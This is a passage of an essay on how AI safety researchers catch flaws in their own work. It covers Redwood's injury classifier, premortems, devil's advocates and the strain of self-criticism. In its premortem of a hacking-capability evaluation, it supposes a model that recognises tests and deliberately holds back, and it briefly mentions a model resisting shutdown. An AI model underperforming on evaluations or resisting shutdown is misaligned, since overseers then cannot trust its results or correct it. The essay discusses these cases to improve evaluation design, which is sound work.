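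DeepMind's team found the weakness in sparse autoencoders by testing them on a task with known answers, not by thinking harder about its own arguments. Linear probes, which take less compute, did better on the task. Theorists who write about AI systems that do not exist yet cannot run such a test. The team also had other projects to move to, and probably had less to lose from a negative result than a doctoral student whose thesis was on sparse autoencoders. The comparison could have been made earlier, since linear probes are older than sparse autoencoders.

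### Redwood's injury classifier

In an older case, researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, later thought they had presented a 2022 result too favourably. They had tried to show that a system could avoid one kind of failure almost completely. A language model continued snippets of fiction, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers improved the classifier by adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool it and developers add them to its training data.

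Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, reported that filtering with a classifier that had not yet been adversarially trained cut the share of injurious continuations on ordinary prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Adversarial training then roughly doubled the time people needed to find an example that fooled the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with a special tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

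Redwood later added a note to its announcement of the project, saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published that September, the team wrote that it had hoped to build a system in which it could find no failures. Failures still turned up in random samples, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some of those that remained were blatant. The team did not claim to have shown that the approach can't work, because its training choices might explain the result.

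When Redwood's researchers wrote the announcement, they already knew their original goal and most of the disappointing results. They later gave these more weight, without having discovered a bug. Similarly, the quiz volunteers' confidence had hardly depended on how strong their reasons against their answers were. Redwood corrected the impression left by the first announcement within a few months, but readers who had seen only that announcement could have kept the impression for years.

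### The flaws nobody found

We can't tell from published self-corrections what proportion of their own flaws authors catch, because nobody has counted the flaws that remain. If researchers report 20 mistakes in their own work, they may have made 25 in all or 2,000. The reports also over-represent authors who are willing to embarrass themselves and flaws that a simple test can expose. Strand found her mistake because a second experiment gave a different result from the first, and many safety arguments are never checked that way.

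Some flaws appear only when somebody asks a question the researchers had not thought of. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a well-known paper in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed the fact stored in the model. Later researchers mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, and the model again answered Rome. The edit may have drowned out the old fact without replacing it. This matters for safety because a developer might think it had deleted dangerous knowledge that was still in the model.

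An organisation can make a rough estimate of the flaws it has missed by having two people check the same work separately. Suppose the author finds 12 flaws and a reviewer finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The reviewer has found half of the author's 12, so if the two searches were independent, she probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total at

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

If two checkers find 16 flaws between them, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimated total of about 20, then about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many bugs are left after an inspection. The estimate is too low if both checkers tend to notice the same easy flaws, and it can't include flaws that neither of them would ever recognise.

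## Whether premortems reduce overconfidence

In a premortem, a project team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise to bring out unspoken doubts while there is still time to change the plan. For example, a junior engineer may doubt that a test is realistic but say nothing because everyone else seems happy with it. Psychologists widely recommend premortems as a remedy for overconfidence, but few experiments have tested whether they work.

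### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
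5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report from contractors at US Department of Energy sites, adds practical advice. Team members write in silence for up to 20 minutes, because the loudest people tend to set the direction in ordinary brainstorming. The team should invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. After the reading, everyone works on remedies together, and each member marks the three risks that worry them most.

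One of Klein's examples concerns software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and the project succeeded.

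### Why an imagined failure might help

Part of the explanation is social. According to an article in McKinsey Quarterly, team members usually get on best at the start of a project, so anyone who raises a problem then can seem disloyal. Once the leader has declared the project a failure, everyone is expected to find problems, and the person with nothing to add feels awkward instead. McDermott (2023) attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged.

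The other part is how the question is worded. When a leader asks what might go wrong, people can reply that probably nothing will, or argue about how likely a problem is. In a premortem the leader asks what did go wrong, which rules out those replies. People also have a rival conclusion to argue for, that the plan failed. Trouche and colleagues expected people to examine an argument most closely when they reject its conclusion, and someone explaining a failure has to reject the conclusion that the plan will work for a few minutes, whatever she believes.

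A researcher working alone should gain little from a premortem if the benefit is mainly social, but about as much as a team member if it comes from the question itself.

### A premortem of a safety evaluation

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a reason to try premortems on safety arguments: a persuasive safety case can hide failure scenarios that nobody has examined.

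Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can break into a corporate network without human help. The evaluators will give the model 20 attempts at each of 30 practice networks. If every attempt fails, the company will release the model without special safeguards against such attacks. The five people who wrote this plan are satisfied with it.

The leader tells the team to imagine that it is next March. The model passed the evaluation in October, and in January criminals used it to break into a hospital's network with almost no effort of their own. The team has ten minutes to write down why the evaluation was wrong.

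| What went wrong | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| The model had basic tools and one hour per attempt. The criminals gave it better tools and a week. | Another team spends two weeks improving the tools, then repeats the test with a longer time limit. |
| The model recognised the practice networks as tests and held back. | The evaluators add copies of real networks, and train a copy of the model on successful break-ins to see whether its score jumps. |
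| A software fault made six of the networks impossible to enter, and the evaluators counted these as failures by the model. | A human expert breaks into every practice network first. |
| The company trained the model further after the evaluation. | Any further training means repeating the test. |
| The model could break in occasionally, but 20 attempts were too few to show it. | The model gets 200 attempts at each of the most realistic networks. |
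| The model got halfway into one network, and a manager worried about the release date called it a glitch. | The team defines success before the test, and somebody outside the team decides borderline cases. |

The team can check the fifth reason with arithmetic. If the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a network, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

The evaluators would thus have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the problem on that network, while criminals who tried 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of getting in. With 200 attempts, the evaluators would almost certainly notice a 5% success rate, but they would still miss a 1% rate about 13% of the time.

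People would seldom raise the sixth reason in an ordinary meeting with the manager present. The second reason has no complete remedy, since the model might recognise the new tests too. The team therefore also decides that, even after a good result, the company may release the model only if it monitors for network attacks.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a similar exercise as part of the decision. The project group imagines bad outcomes that match the harms in its safety case and traces them back to the choices it could most easily have misjudged. It adds any new insight to the safety case and keeps the outline for a later audit. However, the group judges the outline by consensus, so the people who wrote the plan also decide which failure stories deserve attention. Under the same proposal, an independent peer assesses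 a paragraph that justifies the decision, and that peer could usefully read the premortem as well.

### Where the 30% comes from

Advocates of premortems often cite a figure of 30%, which goes back to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. This was the only research Klein cited in his article. According to Klein, they found that imagining a future event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly naming its causes.

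According to *The premortem*, an online review of the research, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their correctness or quality. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could all be trivial.

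Later writers have repeated Klein's version or made a stronger claim. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) tells AI developers that the exercise can improve their ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, gives the figure as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying the outcomes themselves. Mitchell and colleagues' count supports neither claim and can't show whether anyone became less overconfident.

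### Lower confidence

To judge a premortem, we need to know whether it lowers people's confidence, makes that confidence more accurate, and uncovers real flaws, since it could do any one of these without the others. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) argues for judging such methods by calibration.

An experimenter can't tell whether a premortem has reduced overconfidence without knowing how the plans turned out. Suppose two teams each succeed with 70% of their plans, and a premortem lowers the confidence of both by 20 percentage points. If one team was 90% confident and the other 70%, the first becomes well calibrated and the second becomes underconfident.

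Most experiments on premortems have measured only how much confidence falls. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to judge a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five methods. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The researchers attributed this both to treating the failure as certain and to focusing on reasons for it. But nobody carried out the plan, so the students' original confidence may have been reasonable.

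In *Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether imagining any definite outcome would have the same effect as a premortem. Their 53 students read a university email that described a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords. The students rated how likely this plan was to succeed. Some then imagined that it had completely failed and explained why, others did the same for complete success, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the premortem lowered confidence significantly compared with the unrelated task. The difference was large, but each group had only about 18 students.

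The biggest tests are in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), which reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball results, predicted their success at fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. People who did a premortem were also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort.

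The researchers describe the loss of confidence as a reduction in overconfidence. But the results on their 2021 poster, also called *Problems with Premortems*, are ratings of how well people expected to do, and do not show whether those expectations became more accurate.

Experimenters can test calibration directly when their questions have known answers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. However, a calibration course for intelligence analysts seems to have made them less confident across the board without making them better at telling which of their judgements were right. A safety researcher needs that skill more than she needs lower overall confidence, because she has to decide which steps of her work to check again.

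### Real flaws

The best evidence that premortems uncover real flaws comes from an experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six worked on a plan to give a torpedo a new fuse that would set it off near a target as well as on contact. Some teams had learned to do a premortem and others to brainstorm, and all had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes.

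The plan came from a real project that had run into trouble, so the experimenters knew which risks its planners had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation behind the experiment, calls these risks black swans, meaning unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. The premortem teams found more of them. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, judged that the premortem teams also found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan.

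This is encouraging for safety evaluations, which also fail in ways their planners did not foresee. But 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams. Premortems also differ from brainstorming in more than the imagined failure, because people in Klein's procedure first write alone. Keysor and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people produced fewer different ideas when they brainstormed in groups than when they worked separately. A team might get some of the same benefit if its members spent ten minutes separately writing down what could go wrong, without imagining that the project had already failed.

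Another experiment measured how well people carried out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on an experiment in which 48 army cadets at Michigan Technological University (52 in a later count) tackled six obstacle challenges in small teams. Each team used a quick premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. AI safety researchers seldom get feedback as quickly as the cadets, who could see within minutes whether a plan had worked.

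The premortem's advantage is less clear when it is compared with another method that makes people think about failure. Researchers at the same university had 72 people evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but different kinds of reasons. In a further experiment with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. A team with time for both methods might find more varied problems by using both, but the experiments counted responses, and a longer list may not contain more real flaws.

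The contractors' report has the largest record of premortems in ordinary work. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, where teams had listed 1,232 risks, about 32 per session. Premortems found 74% of the 425 risks that ended up on the official registers of the site's projects. Later reviews, which went through each part of a project in turn, found the other 26%.

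The report concludes that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but there was no comparison group. The premortems also came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been found. Later reviews found serious and minor risks in roughly the same proportions as the premortems had, so the premortems had missed some serious ones. A premortem looks like a good first search in a safety evaluation, but a second search still seems worth doing.

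### From a list to a different plan

A team can find a flaw and still leave it in the plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams. Each team held a premortem early in a year-long project to make a computer game. On average, a team gave 17.8 different reasons for failure and proposed 16.7 remedies. Teams commonly worried that their game was too complex, for instance because it had too many levels, but few cut anything.

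Unlike adding a remedy to a list, cutting levels means giving up something the team wanted to make. Similarly, an AI company whose premortem gives it a reason to postpone the release may only agree to run two more tests. Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who had done a premortem were no more likely than others to take action, such as doing research or changing a prediction.

A premortem may restore people's confidence too soon. When Veinott and colleagues asked their students to write down solutions to the problems they had found, confidence rose most among those who had done a premortem. The increase would be sensible if the solutions were good and someone was going to carry them out. A safety team should wait until the new tests have run before it raises its estimate.

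Klein warned about misuse of premortems in a 2019 manuscript, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, written with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors and finance professors. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast interview with all three, describes the manuscript as a detailed look at how to do the exercise properly. One easy way to weaken a premortem is to ask what might go wrong, a question Klein's original article contrasts with his own. Holding the session after the company has announced the release date can also weaken it, because the team has already committed itself. EFCOG advises an early session partly because people feel less guilty about naming risks before the work is under way.

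### Premortems for one person

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a version of the premortem that a person can do alone, called Murphyjitsu after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. *Murphyjitsu*, by Multicore and Styrke, summarises the steps in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. You make a plan, imagine that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed, and notice how surprised you are. If you aren't shocked, you picture the most likely cause, change the plan to prevent it, and repeat until a failure would shock you.

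The Center also tells people to look for causes in themselves and in their surroundings, which might counter the excuses that Gandhi and colleagues observed. A safety researcher who has written "the attackers were unusually skilled" should add at least one reason based on something she did. The Center reports strong anecdotal support for the whole technique, but no formal research.

Keysor and colleagues provide a little evidence that a premortem can work when a person does it alone. In their second experiment, with 43 students, it lowered confidence about equally whether people did it alone or with others. But a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The plan also came from the university's IT department, so the students had no colleagues to offend, and the social benefit that Klein describes had little chance to appear.

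A lone researcher has to think of every reason her plan might fail, and she may miss the same ones she missed while planning. She could ask a language model for more. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with those from GPT-4, an early model, but the comparison was qualitative and preliminary. She need not worry much that a long list of reasons will make her more confident in her plan, since the evidence for that effect is weak.

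The rule of stopping once failure would be shocking is a bigger problem. An overconfident person is shocked by failure too easily, so she will stop too early, even though she needs the exercise most. But one person who tried the technique never reached that point, because they found that the most likely failure was always running out of energy or becoming too anxious to work, and no change to the plan could rule this out. They settled for making plans as reliable as possible.

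A researcher could check her confidence with numerical estimates instead of relying on shock. She would write down the probability that her result will hold before the premortem, and again after she has changed the plan. After a few dozen projects, she could compare both sets of estimates with what happened. Few safety evaluations are ever clearly shown to be right or wrong, so she would have to practise on smaller predictions, such as whether an experiment will give the same result when a colleague repeats it.

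## Whether a devil's advocate helps

In a premortem, everyone on a team criticises the plan for a few minutes. A team can also give the job to one person, the devil's advocate. Her colleagues will probably forgive her criticism because they know somebody told her to make it, but they may also find it easier to ignore for the same reason.

### The Church's advocate and later versions

The role began in the Catholic Church in 1587, when Pope Sixtus V established an office whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Another official, God's advocate, argued in favour. The process could take decades or centuries, so the devil's advocate had far more time than a colleague who takes the other side for ten minutes in a meeting.

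Pope John Paul II reduced the role of the devil's advocate in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from a real opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth writes that the Church found his argument irrelevant, but she suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully.

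Business schools taught executives to use devil's advocates, and some intelligence agencies created permanent teams of critics. Israeli military intelligence set up a department to challenge its own analysts after it failed to foresee the 1973 attack by Egypt and Syria. *Intelligence Supervision*, an INSS review of a book about the department, says the critics' task was to shake the analysts' certainty, but this strained relations and could leave the critics out of everyday discussions. The book recommends more dialogue. It also argues that the department should be judged by whether it sharpens the analysts' work, even if its own assessments turn out to be wrong.

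### The same words, sincere or assigned

Nemeth tested whether it matters that a critic is only playing a part. In her first study, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They chose from eight ranges, the lowest ending at $75,000 and the highest starting above $525,000. Everyone began below $150,000. The experimenters had written all the messages that appeared to come from the other three participants.

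Two of these supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. In some groups the third agreed too. In others, the third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent considered both sides and wrote down more ideas of their own, while others tended to paraphrase what they had read. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting their original position, an effect psychologists call bolstering. Nemeth concluded that the devil's advocate had led people to convince themselves that they were right all along.

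One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One gave no hint of her own opinion, one was known to disagree with what she was saying, and one was known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. The advocate who believed her own arguments had no such effect, although the only difference between her and the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

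Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is acting, since they can't change an actor's mind. A sincere dissenter who persists also shows courage, which makes the others wonder whether they might be wrong. The difference between assigned and sincere dissent could be larger in a real meeting, where nobody gives the advocate a script. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, points out that an assigned critic has little to gain from pressing her case and often doesn't press it very hard.

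But these studies measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, and neither the injury case nor the management problem had a correct answer. A safety team needs to know whether its monitor will miss an attack. Ten creative suggestions for improving it might help, but they might all leave the same flaw unfixed.

### Disagreement among managers

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied a problem closer to the safety team's, which is how far groups search for information that supports the option they already favour. They put 201 employees and managers into 67 groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate, so there were about 17 groups for each combination. Real disagreement did more than a devil's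 advocate to prevent a one-sided search, and the analysis suggests that differences in confidence were an important part of the reason.

Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, summarise their research on groups of two to seven people. A devil's advocate reduced confirmation bias, though less than real disagreement did. The bias appeared after groups had made a preliminary decision, and it was stronger in groups with a directive leader. An AI company that has provisionally approved a release, and whose chief executive wants it to go ahead, should therefore expect its staff to look mostly for reassuring evidence.

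Disagreement can help even when everyone starts out wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave each member of a group part of the evidence on a problem, so the group could find the best option only by pooling it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best option. Groups that began with different preferences found it significantly more often, even if all those preferences were wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. They did better still if somebody had favoured the right option from the start.

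A devil's advocate may also be more useful when the group already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to persist with a losing course of action. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives, then made several decisions in groups of three. Groups were less inclined to stick with a losing choice if their members had started with different preferences and one member also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role makes it easier for people to voice doubts they already have. A research team deciding whether to spend another year on a disappointing method could try the same combination, though its members have more at stake than the study's participants did.

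### Compared with no critic at all

Management researchers have usually asked instead whether a devil's advocate is better than having no critic. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counts 52 studies from fifty years of research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad cites a 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan as evidence that both methods can improve decisions.

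Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the three methods in groups of middle managers who were rising quickly in their companies. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better decisions than groups that sought consensus. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but were less willing to accept their group's decision. With experience, groups made better decisions in less time, and members reacted more favourably.

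According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. The usual comparison was an undemanding one, which Valacich and Schwenk describe in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* as an approach without conflict, based on experts' advice.

Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, reports that a devil's advocate also helped in an experiment he ran with two colleagues. Groups tried to solve a murder mystery in which each member had some clues that the others lacked. In earlier research, groups had done worse than individuals on this task because members failed to share what they knew. Groups with a devil's advocate did much better than groups without one.

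These results are compatible with Nemeth's. Suppose a team finds two of the ten flaws in a safety argument when nobody criticises it, four when it appoints a devil's advocate and six when a colleague really disagrees. A management researcher comparing the devil's advocate with no criticism would report that it helps, while a psychologist comparing it with authentic dissent would report that it is a poor substitute.

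That doesn't explain everything, because Nemeth's devil's advocates seem to have done no good. Part of the reason may be that her advocates typed a fixed argument for one position, whereas Roberto's were free to question assumptions, follow up other people's reasoning and encourage them to think differently. Roberto adds that in his other research, advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones. An advocate at a meeting about the lie detector might therefore do better to ask what else could explain 95% accuracy than to insist that the probe doesn't work.

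None of these experiments involved AI safety researchers. But the managers' tasks are similar enough to a release decision to suggest that a team whose members all agree should appoint a devil's advocate if it would otherwise get no criticism. The team shouldn't treat the exercise as proof that its argument has survived a serious challenge.

### An author arguing against herself

An author who plays devil's advocate against her own paper knows better than any audience that she is playing a role, and she also has to answer the objections herself. She might write "perhaps the probe only detects the instruction to lie", think of a reply within a minute, and end up surer of her result. Nemeth's participants bolstered their views after reading someone else's objections, whereas an author can choose objections she knows how to answer.

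On the other hand, she has no group to persuade and no colleagues watching to see whether she backs down. Nemeth attributes the failure of role-play partly to how people treat someone who is playing a role, which has no obvious equivalent when the author is alone.

The devil's advocate experiments above do not show which consideration matters more, because the criticism always came from somebody else. For example, in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received the devil's advocate treatment in writing or on videotape. The closest evidence comes from the studies in which people gave reasons why they might be wrong. Doing this helped Koriat's quiz volunteers but not the lawyers.

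Nemeth herself approves of one demanding form of devil's advocacy, which she describes in an interview, Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital have researched a stock and decided to buy it, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then have to defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter. She does not say whether it has improved the firm's returns, and because other people question the memo, the writer doesn't do the exercise entirely alone.

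Yudkowsky is more sceptical. *Rationalizing Versus Reasoning* (2008) quotes him recalling his discovery that his mind could invent arguments for anything. He came to think that real reasoning can force people to accept an answer they don't like, and that a method which can support any answer is worthless. He allows that devil's advocacy may help students who have never looked for arguments on both sides. In *Against Devil's Advocacy*, he advises everyone else to find someone who really believes the opposing idea. One reader objected that Yudkowsky couldn't know he was unable to argue for the opposing idea until he had honestly tried.

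Another reader, a mathematician, described a better use of an opposing view. When he wants to disprove a statement, he assumes it is true, without trying to make it sound plausible, and looks for a consequence that contradicts something he already knows. If he finds none, he becomes slightly more inclined to believe it.

The lie-detector researcher's check for the instruction to lie works similarly. She assumes the objection is true and tests a prediction that follows from it, so the result doesn't depend on how sincerely she raised it. If she finishes an hour of devil's advocacy with more confidence but no new test, she has probably been bolstering her original view.

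### Finding people who really disagree

A team can first ask who already has doubts. Before a meeting about the lie detector, the author could ask ten colleagues to write down separately how likely the probe is to work on a different model. If eight of them say about 80% and two say 20%, those two should lead the criticism. The extract in Business Standard recommends choosing critics who sincerely favoured different solutions before the discussion, or assigning roles to experts who know different things.

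The author shouldn't leave out the doubters just because she thinks they are mistaken. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, conclude that dissent tends to improve a group's decisions even when the dissenter is wrong or the others don't value them. If none of her colleagues has doubts, she can ask people outside her group. For instance, someone who has run an experiment on AI scheming could send the draft to Summerfield and colleagues, who have criticised such work.

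Teaching people about their biases seems to be a poor substitute. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) explained a common bias to some groups and gave them an exercise that demonstrated it. These groups discussed more information but made no better decisions. Among untrained groups, those whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions. Klocke mentions a more promising method from earlier research, in which groups first discussed a proposal that nearly everyone disliked. This got them into the habit of criticising, and they then made better decisions on another problem.

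Some people won't put their names to their doubts, particularly if their manager wants the release to go ahead. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, is one solution. Collins explains in *Improving deliberation* that people give their opinions anonymously and independently before any discussion. The organisers then share the answers with everyone, and can repeat the process for several rounds as the group moves towards agreement.

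Anonymity has a drawback that follows from Nemeth's findings. *Conviction by proxy*, an essay on running meetings, points out that when a facilitator reads out an anonymous objection, the group may mistake it for a devil's advocate's, because nobody in the room says they believe it. The facilitator could reduce this problem by saying how many people raised the objection and how confident they were. The objectors could also answer follow-up questions anonymously, so the group has someone to argue with.

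Opponents can also run a study together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Suppose one researcher thinks a model resisted shutdown because it wanted to survive, and another thinks it was confused by contradictory instructions. They could design the dessert experiment that Summerfield and colleagues suggested, and write down beforehand which results would change each person's mind. Each would have a reason to look for flaws in the design that favour the other's view. This takes much longer than a meeting, and the two may still disagree about what the results mean, so it makes most sense for a finding that many later decisions will depend on.

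Finding a sincere dissenter achieves little if the people in charge dismiss her. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) examines why Israel failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Junior analysts and border sentries had warned repeatedly that Hamas was preparing a large assault. One of them, a military intelligence sergeant, had concluded that Hamas was practising a real plan, but a senior officer replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." An AI company could make such a dismissal harder by requiring whoever approves a release to answer each serious objection in writing, and by letting the objector reply before the decision is final.

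## What finding fault with one's own work does to motivation

Ajeya Cotra enjoyed looking for flaws in other people's arguments when she began work on Bio Anchors, her AI forecast. She describes the work in 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews from a charity that gives career advice. She read arguments by her employer's technical advisers, found problems in them and explained what she had learned, mostly to Karnofsky, so she always had something to react to. She found it much harder to start from a blank page and set out her own model for people who knew nothing about it.

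Cotra had an internal draft by November 2019. In January 2020 she began turning it into a report for publication, with a deadline of 9 March, and she was very stressed for most of January and half of February. The draft was about how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world, and when developers would have that much. But there is no single amount, because algorithms improve and the same system takes less computation to train each year. She pictured rigorous readers noticing this and deciding that the report made no sense.

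She thinks worrying about this flaw made the report stronger. But she also thinks people sometimes torment themselves over a concept when they should call it fuzzy and move on, and that it is very hard to know when to do which.

Her fear of looking foolish to critics also made her more thorough, but in the wrong places. The most important question was how much computation the training would take with 2020's methods, and her answer relied on intuitions she couldn't formalise. She felt drawn instead to hardware forecasting, where she could say things that "didn't sound stupid". Because she knew machine-learning experts would read the report, she would write ten pages of reasonable introduction to their own subject, which she calls defensive writing. The input that later proved most wrong was the rate of algorithmic progress, which she had studied least.

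Cotra found the work frightening while she believed she had to produce the right number, because so much depended on how she weighed the arguments. She coped by deciding that her job was to lay out the arguments and build a model that other people could follow and fill in with their own numbers. Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote a report on nuclear war, found the same thought comforting. She told the philosopher Robert Long that anyone who disliked her probabilities was welcome to change them in her model. Like Karnofsky's advice to weaken a claim, this approach helps the author more than it helps a reader who has to act on the number.

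### Criticism of the work and criticism of the self

Hannah Boettcher, a therapist, explains in the same collection how a habit of criticising projects can turn into self-criticism. People who want to do a lot of good get used to asking how a project could be better and which parts of it add nothing. When they ask the same questions about themselves, they look only for what is lacking, and they answer even a compliment with a silent "Yeah, but…". Boettcher advises them to separate their performance from their worth. Anyone trying to do the most good will fall short of the best possible result, and can ask by how much without deciding that they are inadequate.

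The researcher with the lie detector could write in her notebook that her probe may only be measuring the length of the answers. This is a criticism of the work, and she can test it in her next experiment. If she wrote that a competent person would have thought of this a month ago, she would be criticising herself, which gives her nothing to test. *Builder/breaker*, premortems and lists of alternative explanations are all ways of criticising the work. *A cognitive model of moral and nonmoral self-criticism* (2026) describes a similar split in psychology, between useful self-correction, in which people compare their behaviour with a standard and change it, and a hostile judgement of oneself that goes with many mental disorders.

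Criticizing oneself can also make flaws harder for others to find. Another therapist in the collection, Tim LeBon, thinks guilt can be quite useful but shame makes people want to hide, so they don't get help. A researcher who is ashamed of a mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it. This may partly explain why so few of the psychologists who had lost confidence in a finding had said so publicly, though the survey of them is not evidence about shame.

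### Distress, delay, dropped ideas and padding

Self-checking could harm a researcher or her work in four ways, which need not occur together. One is distress. Rodriguez published her nuclear report on schedule, but she hated putting numbers on things she was so unsure about, and told Long that she felt "tortured" as she published it.

Finding fault with one's own work can also slow it down. Howie Lempel, a former chief executive of 80,000 Hours, used to lose the hour before each weekly meeting with his boss, because he had to think about how the week had gone and always concluded that he had failed. Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, has trouble feeling that a project is finished, so he doesn't share his work enough. Rodriguez has held back drafts to improve them first, and says this can mean spending a year on something that early comments would have changed completely.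 For Long and Rodriguez, self-criticism delayed feedback from other people, which would probably have been more useful.

A researcher may also abandon an idea that would have worked because a string of objections has made it feel hopeless. This harm is the hardest to measure, since people seldom write up the projects they dropped. The fourth harm is defensive writing, which affects readers as well as the author. Someone reviewing a safety argument has to read ten pages of uncontroversial claims before reaching the doubtful assumption, and may be tired or reassured by then.

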